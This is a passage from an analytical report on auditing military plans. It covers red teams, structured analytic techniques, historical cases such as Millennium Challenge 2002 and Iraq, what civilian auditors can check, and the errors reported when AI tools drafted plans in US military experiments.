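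In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that the layout of information affected people's answers. They gave 161 university students and staff the same information in one of three forms. The share who chose the answer that suggested they had relied only on supporting evidence was 62 per cent with hypotheses in columns, as Heuer recommends, 67 per cent with plain text, and 39 per cent with hypotheses in rows. The same paper reports a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had no special training for the task. Two-thirds already balanced the evidence for and against, which leaves an intervention against confirmation bias little to correct in such people.

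*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might help. Mandel and Tetlock reject the common view that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*.

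The RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that US intelligence agencies were making more use of structured techniques, such as red teaming and devil's advocacy, but not systematically evaluating them. In a pilot study, the RAND team found that publications based on these techniques considered a broader range of possibilities than others did, though in some of them the key assumptions and the logic behind the technique were unclear. Considering more possibilities is useful in an audit, but the pilot did not show that the broader publications were more often right.

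### Millennium Challenge 2002

Much more was at stake in Millennium Challenge 2002 than in these experiments, whose participants had no careers or budgets at risk. US Joint Forces Command held the exercise in July and August 2002 to try out new ways of fighting. It cost about $250 million, involved more than 13,000 people, and used both computer simulations and live forces. Micah Zenko, a national security researcher, reconstructs it in his book *Red Team* (2015).

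The American side, Blue, faced an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red. When Blue issued an ultimatum and brought its fleet into the Gulf, Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, and he used light signals instead of radio to launch aircraft. Red then fired more missiles at once, from land, sea and air, than the fleet's defences could handle, and sent in small boats packed with explosives. Within minutes, the simulation recorded the loss of at least 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

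The officers running the exercise put the ships back in the game and carried on. They also told Red to switch on air-defence radars, which let Blue find and destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. When Van Riper learned that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own, he stepped aside as commander. He complained that the command had scripted the exercise so that Blue would win, and he feared it would then present its new concepts as proven.

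The command denied rigging the exercise. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the reset by asking whether it was better for a force killed on the first day to sit idle for the next 13 or to be revived and keep experimenting. The command had also scheduled live landings, and the troops were waiting. But in its final report, released years later, the command acknowledged that the controllers had constrained Red to the point where the outcome was scripted and a Blue victory was assured.

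Pace's argument justifies refloating the ships, but not treating what followed as a fair test, because Red could no longer use the tactics that had worked. Still, a single simulation result does not prove that a real fleet would have been lost.

Van Riper led a red team in the wargaming sense, trying to beat Blue rather than review the reasoning in its plan. His attack still exposed two assumptions that a reviewer might have found on paper: that Blue could listen to the enemy's communications, and that the enemy would wait to be attacked. The people whose ideas were being tested controlled the rules, so they could set aside an unwelcome result without refuting it. Planners can do the same to a red team's findings if they decide which ones reach the commander.

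### Why commanders ignore red teams

Zenko draws six conditions for a useful red team from interviews and case studies:

- The boss must support it, and subordinates must know that he does.
- It should be independent enough to be objective, but close enough to understand the organisation.
- Its members should be fearless sceptics who can deliver criticism tactfully.
- It needs a wide range of techniques, so that planners cannot predict its approach.
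- The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it.
- It should do enough red teaming to matter without exhausting or demoralising the staff.

Central Command's red team seems to have failed mainly on the fifth condition. The command's planners accepted in 2013 that the Afghan forces might collapse and still did not plan for a collapse. The second condition is hard to satisfy because its two halves conflict. An outsider may not know how the headquarters works, and an insider may need a good report from the colonel whose plan he is criticising.

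Lack of time is a more defensible reason to ignore a red team. Gerber observes that planners with a deadline tend to favour whatever seems most plausible and least contentious. She argues that red teaming is worth the delay because a false assumption is far more damaging if discovered during an operation, when correcting it can take months or years.

Whether she is right depends on how likely the assumption is to fail. Suppose a review delays the evacuation by two days. The airlift then moves 720 people a day for eight days and leaves 240 behind. If the staff skips the review and the neighbour refuses access, the longer route allows only 360 people a day and leaves 2,400 behind after ten days. The review is therefore worthwhile if the chance of refusal is above 10 per cent, assuming that it would certainly find the problem and lead to a fix. If it would do so only half the time, the chance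 of refusal would need to be above 25 per cent, because a review that misses the problem leaves only eight days on the longer route and 3,120 people behind. The best argument for starting early is that a review may cause no delay at all if it runs while the staff is still writing the plan.

### A red team for every battalion

In *Maximize Your Returns*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Army Reserve officer Oren (2026) argues that brigades and battalions need red teams too, even though they have the least time for review. Oren found that the Army's planning manual mentions red teaming only ten times in more than 400 pages and places trained red teamers mainly in higher headquarters. In September 2024, the Army's personnel system listed 235 red team positions across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve.

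He would have the Army reopen a red team school and require the qualification for some existing planning jobs, rather than create new units. Trained people would then already be present when a battalion began to plan. They would come from different ranks and specialities and take part in every step, rather than joining briefly for the wargame.

This is a practical way around the shortage of people, but the evidence that it would improve operations is weak. Oren relies on doctrine, interviews and historical cases. A retired brigadier general told him that red team analysis had helped the 7th Infantry Division plan its part in the 1989 invasion of Panama. Oren also credits red teaming with the deception before the Normandy landings, when planners worked out how German leaders saw the Allies and invented an army that fit that view. Both cases concern understanding the enemy, and neither shows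 a red team finding a false assumption in its own side's plan. Oren also suggests that red teams could have changed the outcome in Iraq, but nobody can test that claim.

Oren also wants red teams to propose courses of action. That may produce better options, but the team then has a plan of its own to defend and can no longer audit it independently. A battalion could borrow a red teamer from a neighbouring battalion to check the final version.

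### Why operations provide so little evidence

An army can't carry out the same operation both with and without a red team. Plans also change for many other reasons between a review and the operation, such as new intelligence, a new commander or an ally's decision. Gerber's team was right to doubt the Afghan forces, but nobody can tell what Central Command would have done with a contingency plan or whether it would have helped.

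A successful warning can also look like a mistake. Suppose a red team doubts that the neighbour will open its airspace, and diplomats respond by offering inspections that persuade it to do so. The airlift goes smoothly, and the staff may remember the red team's warning as unnecessary.

Secrecy skews the public record further. If a red team persuades a commander to change a war plan, the evidence normally stays classified. When a plan fails badly enough to prompt an inquiry, the public may learn about the warnings that officials ignored. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent red teams that were ignored, and they rarely mention teams whose warnings were wrong.

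Artner and colleagues recommended controlled experiments under conditions close to those of real intelligence work, along with reviews of finished products and interviews with the people who write and use them. Armies could run similar experiments in a series of training exercises by randomly assigning red teams to some headquarters and having judges score the plans without knowing which headquarters had one. Each red team would record its warnings before play began, so that its false alarms could be counted as well as its successes.

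## Which parts of an audit can people without operational expertise do?

The people who learned red teaming at Leavenworth were nearly all officers or officials, and a civilian auditor may have no comparable experience. How much this matters depends on the task, and an audit has five:

| Task | Example from the evacuation plan | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding assumptions in the text | Every flight crosses the neighbour's airspace, but no paragraph mentions permission | Careful reading, and enough familiarity with operations to notice what is missing |
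| Checking arithmetic and consistency | Four 90-seat aircraft making two trips a day carry 720 people | School mathematics, a map and patience |
| Judging political assumptions | The neighbour will cooperate, and the government will accept some casualties | Knowledge of the countries involved and of what their leaders want |
| Predicting enemy reactions | The rebels will shell the runway | Knowledge of the enemy's aims, weapons and habits |
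| Judging physical feasibility | Crews can search and seat 90 frightened people in time for a second trip | Operational expertise or good reference data |

### Finding assumptions in the text

A civilian can find most of the assumptions that planners wrote down, for instance by searching for words like "will" and "typically". It is harder to notice that two parts of a plan depend on the same unstated condition. Research on physics students helps to explain why.

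Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them. Each group made between eight and nine categories on average, but they shared only five of the 20 distinct categories. The undergraduates sorted mainly by what a problem described, such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems that the same law of physics would solve, even when they looked nothing alike. The doctoral students took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

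For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the underlying laws varied separately. One novice labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum.

A civilian could make the same kind of mistake with the evacuation plan. The airlift and the ferries look independent because one uses aircraft and the other ships. An experienced planner might notice that both need buses to bring families out of the city along the same road. If the rebels cut that road, neither will work.

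Experts and novices differ by degree. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre's *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* found that novices relied mostly on surface features but could also use principles, and that surface similarities misled experts too. Mason and Singh's *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* tested three whole classes and got results that contrast with those from 1981, so the eight undergraduates in the 1981 study may be a poor guide to novices in general. A textbook problem also contains everything the reader needs to solve it, which is rarely true of a military plan.

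If novices can use principles, it should help to give civilians a short list of things that limit most operations, such as roads, fuel, crew hours and communications. They could then check whether the main plan and its alternatives depend on the same one. This would catch a shared road but not a limit that only a specialist knows about, so an experienced planner should still review the finished list of assumptions.

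### Checking arithmetic and consistency

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish coherent judgements, which follow the rules of logic and probability, from correspondent judgements, which match the facts. A civilian can check a plan for coherence without knowing anything about aircraft.

Suppose the evacuation plan gives an 80 per cent chance that the neighbour opens its airspace and a 90 per cent chance that the airlift finishes on time. The airlift can finish on time only if the airspace is open, so the second figure cannot be higher than the first. The civilian cannot tell which figure is wrong, but can require the staff to explain them.

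Comparing numbers from different parts of a plan can be even more useful. One page may have the aircraft carrying 720 people a day, while an annex has soldiers searching 60 passengers an hour for ten hours a day. At that rate only 600 people can board each day, so the airlift finishes on the tenth day instead of the ninth. Different officers often write the main plan and its annexes, so each may get his own part right without noticing the conflict.

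Risks that build up over time are another good target. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for the chance that an event happens at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Here f is the chance of the event in one period and T is the number of periods. The formula assumes that f stays the same and that the periods are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance each day that the neighbour closes its airspace, the chance of a closure during a nine-day airlift is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, and a staff that labels a 5 per cent daily risk "low risk" in the plan has probably made this mistake.

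Some people are better at reasoning about probability and logic than others. Mellers, Baker and colleagues found that "superforecasters", whose earlier forecasts of world events had been unusually accurate, equalled or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of consistency and coherence. An organisation that wants civilian auditors could therefore give applicants a short test of probability and logic before assessing their knowledge of the armed forces.

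Civilians will have more trouble when a computer simulation does the arithmetic. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, warns that as predictive models become more complex, fewer people understand them well enough to criticise them. Modellers make some early assumptions only to keep the calculation manageable, and over time even insiders can forget them. An auditor who receives only the model's output should ask for a list of the inputs and record any result that nobody outside the modelling team can reproduce.

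### The escape route at the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy and his advisers believed that if the invasion failed, the men could escape to the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Escape had been plausible from the original landing site near Trinidad, a town at the foot of the mountains. But Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing, and the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs, which was about 80 miles from the mountains and surrounded by swamp. The advisers still believed the men could escape that way. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days and captured more than 1,100 of them.

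Anyone with a map of Cuba could have checked the assumption that the exiles could retreat to the mountains. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, later admitted that he and his colleagues had not fully realised how far away the mountains were. Only someone who knew the exiles' training could have judged whether they could fight as guerrillas once they arrived. But the distance and the swamp in between were enough to show that the fallback needed a closer look.

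The advisers had kept an assumption from an earlier version of the plan after the fact that supported it had changed. Civilians can look for this mistake by mapping every place in a plan, measuring the distances, and asking after each revision which assumptions depended on the old version. For example, if the evacuation staff moves the ferries from the city's harbour to a beach 20 miles away, the plan can no longer assume that families can walk to them.

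Finding the error might not have stopped the invasion. Schlesinger had opposed the invasion in writing but said little when Kennedy's advisers met to discuss it. A civilian who checks the map also needs a way to make the planners respond to any errors.

### Judging political assumptions

Whether the neighbour will open its airspace is a political question, and research on forecasting suggests that specialists have less of an advantage on such questions than one might expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades for a book he published in 2005. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of the book, these experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes the same 33 per cent chance. They were no more accurate in their own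 field than outside it, although their expertise made them more confident.

In the forecasting project that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when they forecast changes of leader or policy. People have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the project did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

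The outsiders who forecast about as well as the specialists were highly educated experts in other fields. The experts outperformed the project's unsophisticated forecasters, who were Berkeley undergraduates. In a civilian audit, a well-read historian or engineer might therefore judge the neighbour's intentions about as well as a specialist on the region, but this evidence doesn't suggest that someone who rarely follows the news could.

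The advantage of expertise also varies by subject. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This may be because technical knowledge, such as how centrifuges work, helps specialists judge what a country can build, whereas no comparable body of knowledge helps predict border changes. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers classified people as experts by education and professional identity, without testing what they knew. The result is consistent with having civilians judge political assumptions and specialists judge technical ones, but it is too weak to prove that this division is right.

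A generalist can start from past cases. For the evacuation, they can count how often countries next to a civil war have let foreign military aircraft through, then adjust for what is different this time. A regional specialist may know something decisive, such as a recent quarrel between the two governments, so the auditor should ask one if possible.

War aims and tolerance for escalation need different treatment because they are partly choices. Expertise cannot establish how many soldiers a government should be willing to lose to rescue 6,000 citizens, or whether it should risk a wider war, so elected leaders have to decide. A civilian auditor can check whether the plan matches their decisions and point out what they have left undecided. If the government has said it will not fight the rebels, but the infantry company has orders to clear them from the hills above the airfield, somebody needs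 to resolve the contradiction before the first flight.

RAND has tried assumption-based planning on a political question that concerned the public as well as experts. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a briefing published in January 2008, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues observe that both expert decision-makers and lay citizens often have trouble comparing such strategies, because terrorism arouses strong emotions and its future course is deeply uncertain. They held two sets of workshops to see whether the method could help sharply divided groups debate the strategies more systematically.

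The workshops tested the quality of a debate, which is only part of an audit. Two groups that disagree about counterterrorism may benefit from learning that one assumes allies will cooperate and the other assumes they won't. They can then argue about the allies instead of each other's motives. But even an orderly debate can end in a bad choice, and a workshop cannot show which strategy would have prevented more attacks. As with the Army study, a developer of the method helped to judge it, since Dewar was one of the briefing's six authors.

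### Predicting enemy reactions

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments in which teams from five universities estimated the chances of events such as changes of national leader and the outcomes of negotiations. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, relied on thousands of volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training people to avoid common errors of judgement. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues) also credits the project with finding talented forecasters, putting people in teams, grouping the best ones together, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms.

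The tournaments measured accuracy by the Brier score, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) defines it as the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. With enough questions, an organisation can use these scores to find out which of its civilians forecast well, whatever their backgrounds.

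These results do not show that amateurs generally beat professionals. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an online review, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two, and the reviewers doubted the quality of those they found. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The reviewers also call it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent, because the comparison behind that figure involved the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts.

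Enemy reactions are also harder to forecast than most tournament questions. Forecasting who will become the next president of Russia doesn't affect the answer, but the rebels will react to whatever the evacuation force does. A civilian with a good forecasting record might use the rebels' past behaviour and need for outside support to estimate the chance that they will attack foreigners at all. Predicting whether they would shell the runway or ambush the buses takes knowledge of what they are able to do, given their mortars, their ammunition and the ground around the airfield.

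Civilians are more useful for adding enemy actions to the list than for ruling them out. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper drew on a career in the Marine Corps when he overwhelmed the fleet's defences. A civilian could have asked what would happen if Red struck first, but probably could not have worked out how many missiles it would take. The RAND team thought outsiders were almost better at imagining what could break an assumption, which supports having them suggest enemy actions but not dismiss any. If a civilian calls an enemy action impossible, an officer who knows the enemy should check that before anyone relies on it.

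### Judging physical feasibility

Civilians are least suited to judging whether a force can physically do what the plan requires. The time needed to refuel, inspect and load an aircraft between trips depends on dozens of details that planners learn through experience, and a wrong estimate can look reasonable to an outsider. For example, someone familiar only with commercial airlines might accept a plan that assumes two trips a day per aircraft, even when that rate is unrealistic.

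A short course would probably not close the gap. In the second physics study, a graduate student classified the 20 problems by their underlying laws but differed from the researchers' analysis on four. A professor differed on one, though he had spent a lot of time thinking about how to solve the problems. A fourth-year physics student used a mixture of laws and surface features. Each result comes from one person, but they suggest that people who know a little about a subject still make some of a novice's mistakes.

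A civilian can find out where a figure came from. Popper describes a problem that the economist Herbert Simon called "uncertainty absorption". People at the lower levels of an organisation know how doubtful a piece of information is, but they pass up a summary that leaves out the doubts. An aircrew might report that it managed two trips a day "in good weather, with trained troops as passengers", but the figure may reach the plan as just "two trips a day". A civilian needs no knowledge of aviation to ask who supplied the figure and under what conditions it held.

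The answer may still need an expert to interpret it. The Pentagon's civilian reviewers can ask the officers they work with, while other civilians would need published planning data, a retired loadmaster or perhaps an AI critic. An auditor who has none of these should record the figure as unchecked, even if it looks reasonable.

### Force levels and the occupation of Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, civilian leaders in the Pentagon questioned military planners closely, mostly about the part of the plan that required the most operational expertise. By some accounts, the existing war plan called for as many as 500,000 troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, pressed Central Command for a smaller and faster force. He and his staff also set aside much of the prepared deployment schedule and approved units in batches.

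Rumsfeld was partly right to push for a smaller invasion force in Iraq. It took Baghdad in about three weeks, and the planners might never have reconsidered their numbers without outside pressure. But the force was too small to keep order afterwards. Looting spread through the capital, and an insurgency followed.

The civilian leaders had made their own assumptions about that period. They expected most Iraqis to welcome the invasion, the police and ministries to keep working, and many of the troops to leave within months. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff and a former commander of peacekeepers in Bosnia, told a Senate committee that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, dismissed the estimate, saying he found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning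 the war.

A civilian could have tested that view with a few public figures. NATO had sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia, which had roughly four million people, or 15 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At the same rate, Iraq's 25 million people would have required 375,000. This comparison shows that Shinseki's estimate was in line with recent experience, and that Wolfowitz needed a better argument against it than that he found it hard to imagine. It doesn't prove that Shinseki was right, because the two countries differed in many ways.

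The political assumptions were well suited to civilian review, but the civilians in charge had made those assumptions and so could not audit them independently. Others in government and the universities warned about the occupation, but nobody had the authority to make the department's leaders defend their assumptions as thoroughly as the planners had to defend their numbers.

Popper writes that the United States easily won the battle in Iraq but did not think enough about the consequences of victory, which left a political vacuum. He attributes such failures partly to the sharp American distinction between civilian policy and military operations. An audit divided between civilians and officers could repeat this mistake. In Iraq, the number of troops needed depended on whether the police would stay at their posts, which was a political assumption. Civilian auditors should pass each doubtful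 political assumption to someone with operational expertise and ask what the plan would require if that assumption proved false.

### Does a checklist give false assurance?

A civilian who works through a checklist and finds nothing wrong may wrongly conclude that the plan is sound, and a busy commander may readily agree. The British analysts trained to analyse competing hypotheses worked more thoroughly than their untrained colleagues but were right no more often. A civilian's completed checklist could likewise look thorough without making the judgement of the plan more accurate.

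Dewar and colleagues, who developed assumption-based planning, wrote in 1993 that the method does not remove the need for critical judgement, and that when the future is very uncertain, the quality of a plan depends on how perceptive and careful the planners are. In his later book, Dewar added that the method is meant to confront uncertainties explicitly and honestly, and is not driven by how likely a plan is to succeed. A civilian could therefore use it correctly, find every load-bearing assumption, and still not know whether the plan will work.

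Supporters of outside review reply that newcomers ask questions which insiders have stopped asking. Dewar traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, often because the assumptions had become too familiar to notice. In the evacuation case, a newcomer might ask whether anyone has checked that all 6,000 citizens want to leave. The staff may have spent so long on aircraft and timetables that they no longer think to ask. If families with elderly relatives refuse to go, soldiers may have to search for them house by house while the aircraft wait.

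Popper notes that planners who are under pressure and pleased with their own work tend to read unclear evidence as encouraging. An outsider is less invested in the plan and, unlike a junior planner, will not have to work with the planners afterwards.

This reply is convincing for finding assumptions, although it rests on the experience of people who promote the method, not on controlled trials. It does not answer the objection when the task is judging physical feasibility. Someone without operational expertise may notice that nobody has justified the second daily trip, but cannot tell whether the crews could make it.

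Civilian auditors can reduce the danger by never giving a plan an overall pass. For each of the five tasks, they could report what they checked, what they found, which questions they could not answer, and who could answer them. For the evacuation, they might confirm that the passenger numbers add up, note that the neighbour's consent is an unsupported assumption, and refer the question of whether two daily trips are feasible to an air transport officer.

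An organisation could measure how reliable a clean report is by inserting known faults of each type into old plans and counting how many the civilians find. If they caught nine in ten arithmetic errors but only one in ten impossible loading times, a commander would know to trust a clean report about the passenger numbers but not about the aircraft.

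## What faults have been found in plans written by AI systems?

An organisation would have to know which mistakes AI planning tools make in order to plant realistic faults in an old plan. The most detailed public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas that compared software with human crews. Army and Marine Corps staffs have also used language models in exercises and described what happened. Most of this evidence concerns tactical problems and training, so it is a weak guide to how a tool would handle a full war plan.

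### Thousands of options in an hour

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, developers have about two weeks to build tools for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. DASH-1, in April 2025, covered what a crew could and should do about something it had found, such as attack it or resupply it, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. The Air Force claimed that AI sped up this work sevenfold, with no more mistakes than people made.

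In DASH-2 that summer, the task was to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand and then built tools to help them. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

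Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran Air Force experiments with AI planning software, told reporters in September 2025 that some of the software's courses of action were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He said the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud and bad weather. He blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances".

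A plan to use an infrared-guided weapon against a target under thick cloud can look sound, because the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it, and it would destroy the target on a clear day. To see the fault, a reader has to know that the weapon finds its target by infrared and that thick cloud blocks infrared.

Henley is more positive in her official account, where she describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". She and Claude could both be right, because a tool with the same error rate as people will make more errors if it writes more options. If each gets one option in ten wrong, a crew that writes three options for each of 20 problems produces about six bad ones, while a tool that writes 300 for each produces about 600. A commander needs only one good option, but a tool that ignores cloud cover when it proposes weapons will also ignore it when it ranks the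 options.

Henley gives no figure for human accuracy in DASH-2. She does say that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This suggests that some faults are easy to fix once found. Even at 90 per cent, though, about 600 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

### The 97 per cent score in DASH-3

DASH-3 was under way by September 2025, although SIGNAL Media dates it to December. This time the tools had to generate whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, refuelling and timing. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid" and that the tools took less than a minute. American, Canadian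 and British operators took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options passed.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, including that the company behind the best tool had prepared the data by adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a headquarters, someone would have to do that work before the tool could start its one-minute run.

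The human score was also probably lower than an experienced staff would achieve on familiar problems. Most of the operators knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems from other fields, allowed them an hour to solve them and constantly pressed them to hurry. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real performance data are classified, everyone used unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered it. The software's advantage here would also matter in a crisis, when staffs have to absorb unfamiliar documents quickly.

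Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score. Henley gives no scores for the others, so a commander who bought one of those could not assume it would do as well.

The result also does not show that developers had fixed the fault from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant statements that a model presents as fact. But a plan that uses an infrared weapon that fails in cloud would not count as a hallucination under this definition, because every item in the plan is real.

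One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She was describing how close those options were to finished, while the 97 per cent score is the share of options that passed, so the two figures are consistent.

### What "viable" leaves out

Henley does not explain how the judges scored viability. An autumn 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Ohlund lists similar factors that the tools took into account: risk, fuel, time, routes and the grouping of forces. Viability in this sense is close to the test of feasibility in US doctrine.

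A feasible plan can still defeat its political purpose. In the evacuation case, judges could fairly call an airlift viable if it had enough fuel and seats and a sensible route, even if it drew the infantry company into a fight with the rebels, which the government had ruled out. The published criteria don't cover whether an operation would widen a war, whether allies would accept it or whether the result would be worth the casualties.

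Like feasibility, viability depends on what the scenario assumes, such as open airspace. According to War on the Rocks, experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some DASH-3 options unworkable. The essay gives no examples and Henley doesn't mention any, so this is weaker evidence than Claude's account of DASH-2.

### Later experiments, with fewer figures

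In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, in which software recommended what to do about a target, chose weapons, and then built courses of action around them. Linking steps in this way can compound errors. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, only 73 per cent of the finished plans would be free of errors.

According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, airmen and members of the Space Force tested the software's decision logic, looked for its limits and reported them to developers sitting behind them. The quality of the courses of action rose markedly in the second week. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. The data were still being analyzed when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared in July, and Ohlund offered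 early trends in speed but no viability score. Another sprint ended in September. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes data on the operators' workload but gives no accuracy results.

### Errors in a brigade's orders

An Army brigade used AI more cautiously and still found many errors. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe serving on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Officers worked out the courses of action themselves. The lead plans officer then talked through the chosen concept for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

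The staff found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that help a commander coordinate movement) and names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some calculated travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The staff section heads caught these errors because they refused to assume that AI output had already been checked.

These faults arose even though people had supplied the plan, so an auditor can't assume that an order is sound because officers devised its concept. Small timing errors can also have large effects. Suppose the evacuation crews can work 12 hours a day and the plan allows six hours for each round trip, so that each aircraft makes two trips a day. If a trip really takes six and a half hours, each aircraft makes only one, and the airlift misses its deadline by a week.

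The evidence from the brigade is only one staff's account of its own work, and the captains do not say how many errors the drafts contained. They also do not compare the drafts with orders typed by hand by tired officers, which also contain mistakes.

### A missing constraint and a missing island

Two exercises at the US Army War College involved larger problems. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame about the Army's forces in the Pacific. One team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. Its first recommendation looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the team built on it. The players noticed the problem 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the system. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

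Earlier that month, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario, their proposals and the model's output all left out Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The Taiwan case is weak evidence for this, because a model's training data contain a great deal about China and Taiwan. The model may have addressed only the subjects in its prompt, which would be a different weakness and perhaps easier to correct. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer models may not repeat its mistakes.

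They also cite an experiment with Army staff officers at Northern Command, in which language models could not be relied on to calculate, reason about geography or remember information over long periods. The errors at Fort Polk fit this description, since working out travel times requires both arithmetic and geography.

### Where Marine Corps students relied on the model

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) records when students used the model but does not count errors in the plans. Students used it most early in planning, especially during mission analysis. They also used it more when working outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when he had to plan supplies. Experts who consulted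 it about their own subject often found the answers redundant.

This makes sense for learning the basics of an unfamiliar field, but newcomers are the least able to spot an error like the infrared weapon in cloud. A mistake made as early as mission analysis can also carry into every course of action.

Other schools and commands now have people check AI output as part of the exercise. At Fort Leavenworth, staff college students met in November 2025 to validate an AI system's account of how an enemy would react (Hauck, 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*). That month, US Space Command used three AI tools to help develop its 2026 campaign order. Staff verified the results in a process that one of the command's analysts called "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*).

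### What was in use or on trial by late 2026

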